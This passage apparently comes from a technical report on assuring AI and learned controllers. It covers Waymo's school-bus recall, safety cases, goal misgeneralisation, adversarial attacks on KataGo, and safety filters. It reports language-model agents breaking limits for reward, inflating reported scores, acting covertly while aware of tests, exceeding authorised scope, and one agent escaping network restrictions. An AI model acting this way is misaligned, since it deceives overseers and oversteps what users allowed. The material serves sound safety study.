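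Finally, the system has to stay the same. A fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nothing limits how much worse the fix could make the system. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. Retraining changes more than most fixes do. It can alter thousands or millions of parameters at once, and the new controller may reach the same test score by a different rule.

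The strict response to retraining is to start counting failure-free runs again. If the old controller had a million such runs and the retrained one has 10,000, the bound on the failure rate goes from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000, which is a hundred times weaker. An engineer may reasonably object that this discards too much evidence, since the two controllers had the same data, reward and hardware, but the statistics do not determine how much credit to carry over. Littlewood and Strigini accept step-by-step improvement as evidence only when the parts of a system interact in simple, well-understood ways, and a neural network's parameters do not.

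### Waymo's driving record

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven far enough for these limits to matter in practice. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote that Waymo's driving system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. When Kalra and Paddock were writing, Google's whole test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

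A hundred million miles is plenty for comparing injury rates but too little for comparing death rates. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the death rate could still be as high as 3 per 100 million miles (by the rule of three, at 95% confidence), nearly three times the rate for human drivers in 2013. Lowering that limit to the human rate would take about 275 million miles without a death. At two million miles a week, the fleet would reach that mileage in early 2027.

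Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes Waymo as claiming twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, a reduction of about 92 per cent. This comparison depends on the human benchmark as well as on Waymo's own crashes per mile. Kalra and Paddock had warned that unreported crashes make human drivers look safer than they are, while a national average that includes motorcycles overstates the danger of driving a car. The human rate also changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

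The ratio is also less certain when it rests on few crashes. If Waymo's cars had four such crashes where human drivers would have had 48, the ratio would be twelve, but the true ratio could plausibly be as low as about five. Even then, only severe errors in the benchmark would cancel the improvement. The bigger weaknesses are that Waymo calculated the figure itself and that an average over all driving can hide a particular situation the cars handle badly. NHTSA is investigating a crash in January 2026 in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in California.

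Waymo's driving record measures the whole car's performance, and the car combines trained neural networks with several kinds of sensor, detailed maps and hand-written software. The networks recognise road users, predict their movements and help plan the car's path. A low crash rate is therefore evidence that learned components can be part of a safe system, but it does not show how much of the safety came from training.

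### Passing stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a Waymo car with nobody at the controls drove past a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Given how many miles Waymo's cars had driven, the agency judged that similar incidents had probably already happened.

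According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again before its lights went off or its stop arm folded back. Waymo had given the cars features to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses, and these features overrode the reason for stopping. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that a car might have determined that it was in the bus's way and "reasoned that it should proceed in order to cease impeding the other vehicle". The explanation leaves unclear whether a neural network or a hand-written rule made that decision. Waymo said that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians as they passed and that no collisions had resulted.

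The recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November. The first 100 million miles came before the versions that Waymo identified as faulty, so they could not have revealed a fault that a later release introduced. At its usual pace, the fleet would drive about 22 million miles in the eleven weeks between the two dates. An engineer who restarted the count at each release could use those miles to show, at best, a death rate below about 14 per 100 million miles, more than twelve times the human rate.

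Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November. It believed they now performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The violations continued:

- **November 2025:** The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said that updates were in place. Some of these cars may not yet have had the update.
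- **December 2025:** Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour test with seven of the district's buses. The district's transport director told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that two or three more violations followed. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes one on 19 December, when an adult and a child were crossing.
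- **January 2026:** The district's total reached 24. Incidents on 12 and 14 January became part of an investigation by the NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, which studies accidents and recommends changes. It counted 3,067 vehicles in the recall and had not yet determined the probable cause.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a fix worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo completed the fix. NHTSA has not yet found that the fix failed or established what caused the later incidents.

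Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the software fix, so the fix did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced their rate. The affected versions ran for about three months before the fix, while the query opened almost a year after it. If there had been 20 incidents in the first three months and 30 in the next twelve, the monthly rate would have fallen from nearly 7 to 2.5 even though most incidents came after the fix. NHTSA has not published its total, as Bot Mutiny notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate the rates. A proper rate would also require the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus. Miles driven are a poor substitute for that number, just as SeaWorld's session count was a poor substitute for time spent in the water with a whale.

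The same gap makes the comparison with people difficult. Cameras on Austin's 519 school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers. Waymo's 24 can't be compared directly with that total because Waymo runs a small share of the city's traffic. The company told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. If its cars had met 3,000 stopped buses in that time and every violation had led to a citation, the rule of three would put the violation rate below one in a thousand encounters. But cars meet fewer school buses when schools close for the summer, and a violation can lead to a citation only if a person or camera notices it.

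Waymo kept finding other faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, and NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers up to 3,871 units. Both situations are a small part of ordinary driving, so the cars could have these faults and still have a good overall safety record.

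### Building an assurance argument

Because no single kind of evidence is enough, safety engineers combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted an existing method for machine learning, called AMLAS, to controllers trained by reward. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages:

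1. **Scoping.** Describe the system and its surroundings, and decide which safety requirements the learned controller must meet.
2. **Requirements.** Put these into a form that engineers can train and test for.
3. **Data.** Plan the training, the developers' own tests and a separate verification.
4. **Learning.** Design the reward, train candidate controllers and choose the best.
5. **Verification.** Have an independent team test the chosen controller against a plan that the developers have not seen.
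6. **Deployment.** Test the controller inside the complete system and keep a log of its errors.

Each stage produces part of the argument with its supporting evidence. If a requirement fails, the team returns to an earlier stage.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal with limited energy. Its surroundings contain an obstacle and eight unsafe zones that could damage the goods. The vehicle must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle on at most 10 per cent of missions. Training rewarded progress towards the goal and deducted 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.

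The verification team ran random trials like the developers' own, plus 250 in which the vehicle started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. They also used model checking, building a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 further runs and checking the requirements against it.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
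| Developers, 1,000 random runs | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verifiers, 500 random runs | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed every general test but failed two requirements in the targeted one, and Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage. The 250 well-chosen runs exposed a weakness that had been hidden in the average of 1,500 random ones. This is a strong argument for having an independent team search for weaknesses, though the targeted test depended on someone thinking to start runs near the obstacle.

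The passes are also weaker evidence than they look. A success rate of 60.2 per cent in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 57 to 63 per cent, so it does not establish that the vehicle meets the 60 per cent requirement. The 57.6 per cent in the targeted test could likewise have fallen below 60 by chance. The time spent in unsafe zones rose by half, which is firmer evidence of a problem. The collision rate in that test met its limit, but with only 250 runs the true rate could be about 11 per cent.

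The team must also use judgement in interpreting its requirements. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the tests compare it with an average. An average of 15.5 steps could include many missions over 20, so the team has weakened a hard constraint to a limit on the average without choosing to.

Other judgements are made earlier in the process. AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as correct and leaves their justification to the wider safety case. The 20-step limit came from a structured review of hazards, and the 60 per cent minimum came from knowledge of the job. The example also assumes that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, and Imrie and colleagues plan to use a physical robot to study what happens when it does not. The printed formulas for the formal properties swap the labels for a collision and for reaching the goal, so one property,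 taken literally, requires a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning.

Anyone making a safety case for Waymo's school-bus fix would face the same choices. They would have to decide how often, if ever, a car may pass a stopped bus, how many encounters to count, and which combinations of lights, road layout and bus to stage. The four-hour test in Austin was targeted evidence of this type, but the violations that followed suggest it missed something. The method organises such evidence and makes gaps easier to see, but people still decide how much weight each piece deserves.

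If the developers in Imrie and colleagues' example retrain their vehicle, the verifiers have to repeat every test on the new controller. They also need new targeted tests, because the developers now know about the old ones and could train the vehicle to pass them.

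## Experiments on systems trained to stay within limits

In an experiment, researchers can train a controller themselves, change one condition at a time and count the failures. They cannot repeat Waymo's training this way to find out why its cars passed stopped school buses, but they have run such experiments on video-game agents, Go programs and language models. Training usually dealt well with the failures the trainers had prepared for, so the most useful results come from situations they had not prepared for.

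### A capable agent with the wrong goal

CoinRun is a video game in which a player starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. A program generates a new layout for every level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to get there reliably.

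Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to a random place in each level. The agents still dodged the enemies and got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. They think this may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a skilled agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach much worse situations.

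The reward in this experiment was correct. In training, running to the right always collected the coin, so the goal of running right and the goal of getting the coin earned the same reward. A larger reward for the coin would not have distinguished between them. The warehouse robot that braked for orange vests had the same problem.

A simple success rate can hide this failure. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, since a player can pick up a coin in passing. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

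Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin in a random position in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents go for it far more often, and that more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins in any part of it.

A little variety helped less in a second game, where an agent had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent still went to that corner when the researchers put the cheese elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner. The agents kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. The amount of variety that works for one task is therefore a poor guide to how much another task needs.

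In a third game, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

The researchers also examined the CoinRun agent's two networks. One chooses actions, and the other, called the critic, estimates the reward still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a coin made no noticeable difference to them. An engineer who relied on those estimates would expect the agent to stop at the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The two networks had learned different wrong goals, so examining only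 one of them would have been misleading about what the agent would do.

The researchers used small games and inferred the agents' goals from their behaviour. They also proposed a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all. It worked in a small grid world, but they concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger ones. Their remedy in CoinRun depended on knowing that the coin's position mattered, just as the remedy in the vest example depends on someone thinking of the vest.

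### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go seems to leave less room for such surprises, because its rules never change and a program can play an enormous number of games against itself. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned this way and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether this strength also made it reliable. They trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker could make only legal moves, but it could query KataGo's network to predict its replies.

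The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that chose its moves without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. The rule hardly weakened KataGo, which won 456 of 1,000 games against its unmodified self. Because the failure was a single recognisable action, one rule could prevent it.

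The second attacker, trained with about 14 per cent as much compute as KataGo, found a weakness that was harder to fix. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often reversed this estimate only one move before the capture.

KataGo normally looks ahead before it moves, and researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it at that level. At ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

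The attacker lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent.

Many amateurs and professionals had used KataGo since its release in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness until a program that searched for weaknesses found it.

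### Training the weakness away

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions that contained such rings. The original attacker gradually stopped winning, and by May 2023 it lost all 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, with about half as much computation as before. It won 47 per cent of 400 games against the retrained KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same strategy.

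Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the developer's own method, with more positions and more training time than before. In the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a transformer, in case the weakness came from the older design that most Go programs shared.

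| Defence | Against attackers it had already met, or the original one | Against an attacker trained to beat it, at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in KataGo's training, up to May 2024 | Defended well against the original attacker | Attacker won 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final version lost a low single-digit percentage of games | Attacker won 42% |
| Transformer network | Lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, at 512 visits | Attacker won 78% |

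The rings that defeated the defended programs differ in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them. These differences look minor to people, and Tseng and colleagues say that humans can easily handle every version. Each round of training taught KataGo to deal with the versions it had met, but this did not carry over smoothly to the next ones. Another attacker found a different weakness, which made KataGo needlessly give away two stones. This attacker won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but did less well against deeper search.

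Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that reason as it does. A comment on the LessWrong post about *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, similarly argues that rings are so rare when KataGo plays itself that it has too little data to learn them. The comment adds that any one attacker exploits one or two of the resulting flaws and leaves many others undiscovered.

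The defences gave some protection. *Beyond the Board* reports that one new attacker won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits but only 27 per cent at 65,536. After the nine rounds, another newly trained attacker won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, but its success at 4,096 visits levelled off at 4 per cent. Tseng and colleagues found that training against any fixed attack took little computing, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. In their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

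The KataGo project released its first version with support for transformers in July 2026 and began moving its training games to the new networks in August. It described them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. They may still have the weakness, since KataGo was already superhuman when the first attackers beat it, and Tseng and colleagues' own transformer was vulnerable.

A warehouse robot does not usually face an opponent that trains for months to defeat it, so these win rates exaggerate its risk in ordinary use. They are more relevant to a language-model agent that reads messages and web pages from strangers, some of whom may be looking for a weakness.

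### When breaking a rule earns more reward

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* tested language-model agents on tasks with written limits. The Go and CoinRun experiments did not test this, because Go players have no reason to break the rules and the CoinRun agents had no safety rule to obey. The starting model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion adjustable numbers and is small by 2026 standards. In one family of tasks, the agent had to complete computing jobs using its own resources and a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit, but the software let the agent exceed it, and extra requests let it complete more jobs and earn more reward. The agent could always finish the basic task within the limit.

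The study compares the original model with two versions that received further training. One trained on task reward alone, while the other lost one point for any run in which it broke a rule. On the request tasks, 48 attempts under each condition gave these results:

| | Original model | Reward alone | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule, tight allowance | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Broke a rule and provably gained by it | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
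| Share of useful work done, tight allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Share of useful work done, generous allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training with reward alone made the model more productive. An evaluator who tested it only with a generous allowance would have seen nearly perfect work and no sign that it would exceed a tight allowance. On a different task, which rewarded the agent for reports on software repairs, reward training raised the reported score close to its maximum while the actual repairs got worse. The original model broke a rule in one of 48 attempts on this task, and the reward-trained model broke a rule in all 48.

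In one comparison, reducing the share of training tasks that rewarded rule-breaking delayed the behaviour but did not prevent it. Two models trained for the same time, one on tasks that all rewarded rule-breaking and the other on a mix in which only a quarter did. On the request tasks, the first model broke the rules profitably in 81.3 per cent of attempts and the second in 18.8 per cent. When training on the mix continued to 128 updates, the rate rose to 97.9 per cent, or 47 of 48 attempts.

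A model's clean record before training was also a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. On nine of the request tasks, the original model broke no rules in 36 attempts, but after training on reward alone, a model broke them in 32 of 36. This supports restarting the count of failure-free runs after retraining.

The penalty changed the outcome without making the agent overly cautious. With a generous allowance, the penalised model used the extra requests within the rules in 93.8 per cent of attempts. It did more useful work than the original model. The model trained on reward alone did more still under both allowances, although under the tight one it did so partly by breaking the rules. None of the 48 penalised attempts broke a rule profitably, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

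The penalty worked much better when applied before the model had learned the shortcuts. A model that had already learned them still broke rules in 34 of 48 attempts on the request tasks after further training with the penalty, compared with 44 of 48 after further training without it.

### What the remaining failures mean for assurance

The study then gave the models tasks they had not trained on, in which the requirements changed partway through. For example, an owner might change the rule for checking a product after it had passed, so that the agent needed a new report and a new approval before publishing. The table shows how often each model finished the job without breaking any rule.

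| Unseen tasks | Original model | Reward alone | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tasks with changing evidence requirements | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| The same kind of task, as warehouse operations | 77.1% | 52.1% | 87.5% |
| The same kind of task, as public services | 27.1% | 33.3% | 45.8% |
| 32 tasks that also withdrew and restored permissions | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |

The model trained with the penalty had the highest score in every row. It did better on these approval rules without having trained on them, so it had learned something broader from the penalty than a limit on requests.

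On the 32 tasks in the first row, the model with the penalty succeeded in 57 of 64 attempts. The other seven (10.9 per cent) completed all the work and produced a correct result but broke a rule along the way, so an inspection of the finished product would not have caught the failures. The study established for only two of the seven that the violation scored more than any compliant run could. The other five look more like mistakes than shortcuts that raised the score, and a larger penalty might do little to prevent them.

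Seven violations in 64 attempts are compatible with a true violation rate of about 20 per cent, even if the attempts are independent, and they are not fully independent because the agent tried each task twice. If the rate really is 10.9 per cent and an agent carries out ten such jobs a day, the chance of at least one violation each day is more than two in three. A developer claiming a rate below one in 1,000 would need about 3,000 attempts without a violation, and this model would be unlikely to complete even 50 without one.

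The public-services row may be more worrying for assurance than the 10.9 per cent. The public-services tasks had the same structure and rules as the warehouse tasks, with different descriptions and tool names, yet their success rate was barely half that of the warehouse tasks. A developer who tested only the warehouse version would have greatly overestimated the model's reliability elsewhere.

In these experiments, unlike in real deployments, the software recorded every violation, so the penalty never missed one. If people or imperfect monitors had to detect violations, training could reward the ones they missed. The results come from a single small model, and *Shortcuts and Boundaries* leaves open whether larger models would respond the same way.

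### Training models not to act covertly

Some violations are hard to record because the agent conceals them. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a measurable substitute for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers do not want.

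Deliberative alignment teaches a model written principles and trains it to reason about them before it acts. Here the principles ruled out covert action. The researchers tested the models in more than 180 settings that differed from the training tasks, grouped into 26 evaluations. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models, from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for the smaller o4-mini.

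However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be taking a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The researchers could not rule out that awareness of being tested caused part of the improvement.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model acts covertly in 0.2 per cent of the situations it recognises as tests and in 5 per cent of all others. If it recognises 95 per cent of the tests, the measured rate is

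0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.44%

In ordinary use, where nothing suggests a test, the rate would be 5 per cent, more than ten times as high. The training might still have helped, because awareness of testing could also have lowered the 13 per cent measured before training. But the 0.4 per cent figure would not be safe to use in an assurance argument.

More tests of the same kind would not help, just as more rehearsals of SeaWorld's recall signals would not have helped. The researchers could study the effect only because they could read the models' reasoning in ordinary English, and they warned that reading it would become less dependable if models' reasoning moved away from ordinary English.

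### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

A year later, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), OpenAI found in internal tests that GPT-6.1 Astra showed more of what the company called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, within ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, for longer tasks with less human help, but said on 28 September that it had dropped the plan.

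The other problem was staying within the scope of what the user had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes tests in which the model continued a project without asking permission, or used external tools when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done.

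Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the same model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Reward-only training in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* similarly led to more work done and more limits broken. However, OpenAI has not established that its model got worse for the same reason, and it planned to investigate the cause while continuing to refine the underlying model.

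These reports give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short or how strict OpenAI's standard is. The UK government's AI Security Institute did test the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises before OpenAI released it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the earlier model completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which took a smaller set of tests.

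In some runs GPT-6 Astra went on attacking after the instructions said that anything not listed was out of bounds. In others it identified an action in its reasoning as outside the permitted scope and carried it out anyway. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it said that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some of its behaviour. The figures therefore describe the trained model on its own, which is what matters for judging behavioural training, but do not estimate how often the released product would do the same.

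The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra can be counted in favour of testing, since internal tests found the problem before the public had access. People outside the model decided to withhold it, which is a procedural barrier. Other events of 2026 showed that such models could also cause trouble before release. In one case, an agent got past OpenAI's network restrictions during training.

### Two readings of the same reductions

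Optimists can point to the size of the improvements. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* tested its models in 288 attempts at new request tasks, with varied limits and wordings. The model trained on reward alone broke the rules profitably in 135 of them, the original model in 10 and the model trained with the penalty in one. If every covert action did equal harm, the reduction in o3's rate of covert actions would remove about 97 per cent of that harm. Few safety measures in any industry do as well, and behavioural training also works on hazards that no physical barrier can block.

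Training also changed behaviour beyond the examples it covered. Placing coins at random in 2 per cent of levels changed how agents played the rest, and penalising a model for exceeding a request limit made it more careful about approvals. On this reading, the remaining failures call for more varied training, and developers who have already reduced a failure rate thirtyfold have some reason to expect they can reduce it again.

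Pessimists reply that a system can have a low average failure rate, as Waymo does for crashes, and still handle a particular situation badly. A thirtyfold cut in the average does little for a user who meets that situation every day. KataGo's defences reduced one attacker's wins to zero, but a modified version of that attacker then won nearly half its games.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether anything will search for the remaining failures once the system is in use. People in a warehouse do not try to make the robot hit them, so its average failure rate is a reasonable guide to its risk as long as conditions stay the same. A customer-service agent that can issue refunds will meet people who try one request after another until something works. For that agent, the amount of computation needed to find a failure matters more than the average failure rate, and the Go experiments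 suggest that this can be a small fraction of the computation used in training.

Further reward training can also find a model's weak points. If breaking a rule increases the reward, continuing to train the model for productivity is likely to find and reinforce violations unless the developer reliably detects and penalises them.

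## Software that overrides unsafe actions

A safety filter replaces any command that could take the machine out of its safe set, however the learned controller arrived at that command. A filter can therefore support a hard constraint even for a controller that nobody can verify, as long as the filter's assumptions hold.

### How a filter decides

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving towards a wall at 1.5 metres a second. Its brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond and then reduce its speed by 3 metres per second every second. If v is the speed, t the delay and b the braking rate, the robot needs this distance to stop:

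v·t + v²/(2b) = 0.15 + 0.375 = 0.525 metres

The filter has to start braking while at least that much space remains. The same formula defines the robot's safe set, which consists of every combination of speed and distance that still lets it stop in time. At 1 metre a second it needs about 0.27 metres, and at 2 metres a second about 0.87. Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as continuing at 1.5 metres a second.
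2. The filter predicts where the robot will be at the next check if it obeys.
3. If the robot could still stop from there, the filter passes the command on unchanged.
4. If not, a backup controller applies the brakes.

With 0.70 metres left, the robot would have 0.55 metres at the next check, so the filter lets it continue. With 0.60 metres left, it would have 0.45 metres at the next check, which is too little to stop in, so the backup brakes immediately and the robot stops 7.5 centimetres from the wall.

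In one form of this arrangement, the simplex architecture, a simple, trusted controller stands by to take over from a complicated one. *RECREG* traces later filters back to this design (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026). Engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the check that decides when it takes over. A wheeled robot's backup may be just a brake, but an aeroplane's backup has to be able to fly because the aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air.

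### Shields built from a written rule

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to generate a filter, called a shield, from a written rule. Its example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litres a second flow out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

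They write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens when. G means "at all times" and X means "one second later". The rule that a valve must stay closed once it closes is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

An algorithm then builds the shield:

1. It converts the rules into a small automaton that keeps track of whatever matters for them, such as how long the valve has been closed.
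2. It combines this automaton with a coarse model of the surroundings, which an engineer supplies and which must allow for everything that could really happen.
3. It treats the result as a game. On each turn the surroundings choose the next water level, then the controller chooses a valve setting. The controller loses if it breaks a rule.
4. It finds every position from which the controller can avoid losing forever, whatever the surroundings do.
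5. In use, the shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these positions.

For the tank, the game has 602 positions. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nobody draws water. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in the model.

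A shield can give the controller a list of permitted actions, or it can let the controller choose freely and correct unsafe choices. The second arrangement also works with a controller that was trained without a shield. If the shield runs during training, the engineer has to decide what reward a blocked proposal should earn. A penalty discourages the proposal but does not guarantee that the trained controller will stop making it. If the proposal earns the same reward as the safe action that replaced it, training does not discourage it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

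Goodall and Belardinelli point out that engineers usually build the coarse model from prior knowledge and make it pessimistic. They think the original kind of shield is therefore practical only in known environments or for simple rules.

### Barrier functions and predictive filters

Shields work with a finite list of situations, whereas speed and distance vary continuously. A control barrier function h measures how far inside the safe set the machine is. It is positive inside the set, zero at the boundary and negative outside. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

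dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all. Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's proposal.

For the robot and the wall, let d be the distance and a the acceleration, and ignore the delay. A suitable function is h = d − v²/(2b), the space that would be left over after an emergency stop. The condition then becomes

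a ≤ b·(αh/v − 1)

If α is 2 per second, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second may not speed up when it is 1.125 metres from the wall. At the same speed, it must slow by at least 0.6 metres per second every second when it is 0.975 metres away, and by the full 3 metres per second every second when it is 0.375 metres away. The robot therefore slows gradually instead of braking hard at the last moment.

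Finding h is the difficult part. Plain distance would not work for this robot, because distance changes at the rate −v, which contains no acceleration, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) adds that finding a barrier function requires knowledge of how the machine moves, or data about it. The condition can also require harder braking than the machine can deliver.

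They used a different type, the predictive safety filter, which needs no formula for the whole safe set. Many times a second it searches for a short plan of H commands, u₀ to u_{H−1}. In its simplest form the search is

minimise ‖u_proposed − u₀‖²

subject to three conditions. Every predicted state must stay within the limits for any model error up to a stated size. Every command must be one that the machine can carry out. The plan must also end in a terminal set, a region where a trusted controller can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely. The filter applies only u₀ and then searches again. At the next step the rest of the old plan is still valid, and the trusted controller can extend it by one more command, so at least one safe plan always exists. The price is an optimisation problem at every step, and a barrier function can be much faster.

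### Whether filtering lowers performance

Engineers have long suspected that filters make learned controllers perform worse. A controller that does not account for the filter may repeatedly push the system toward the limit while the filter pushes it back, causing jerky motion called chattering.

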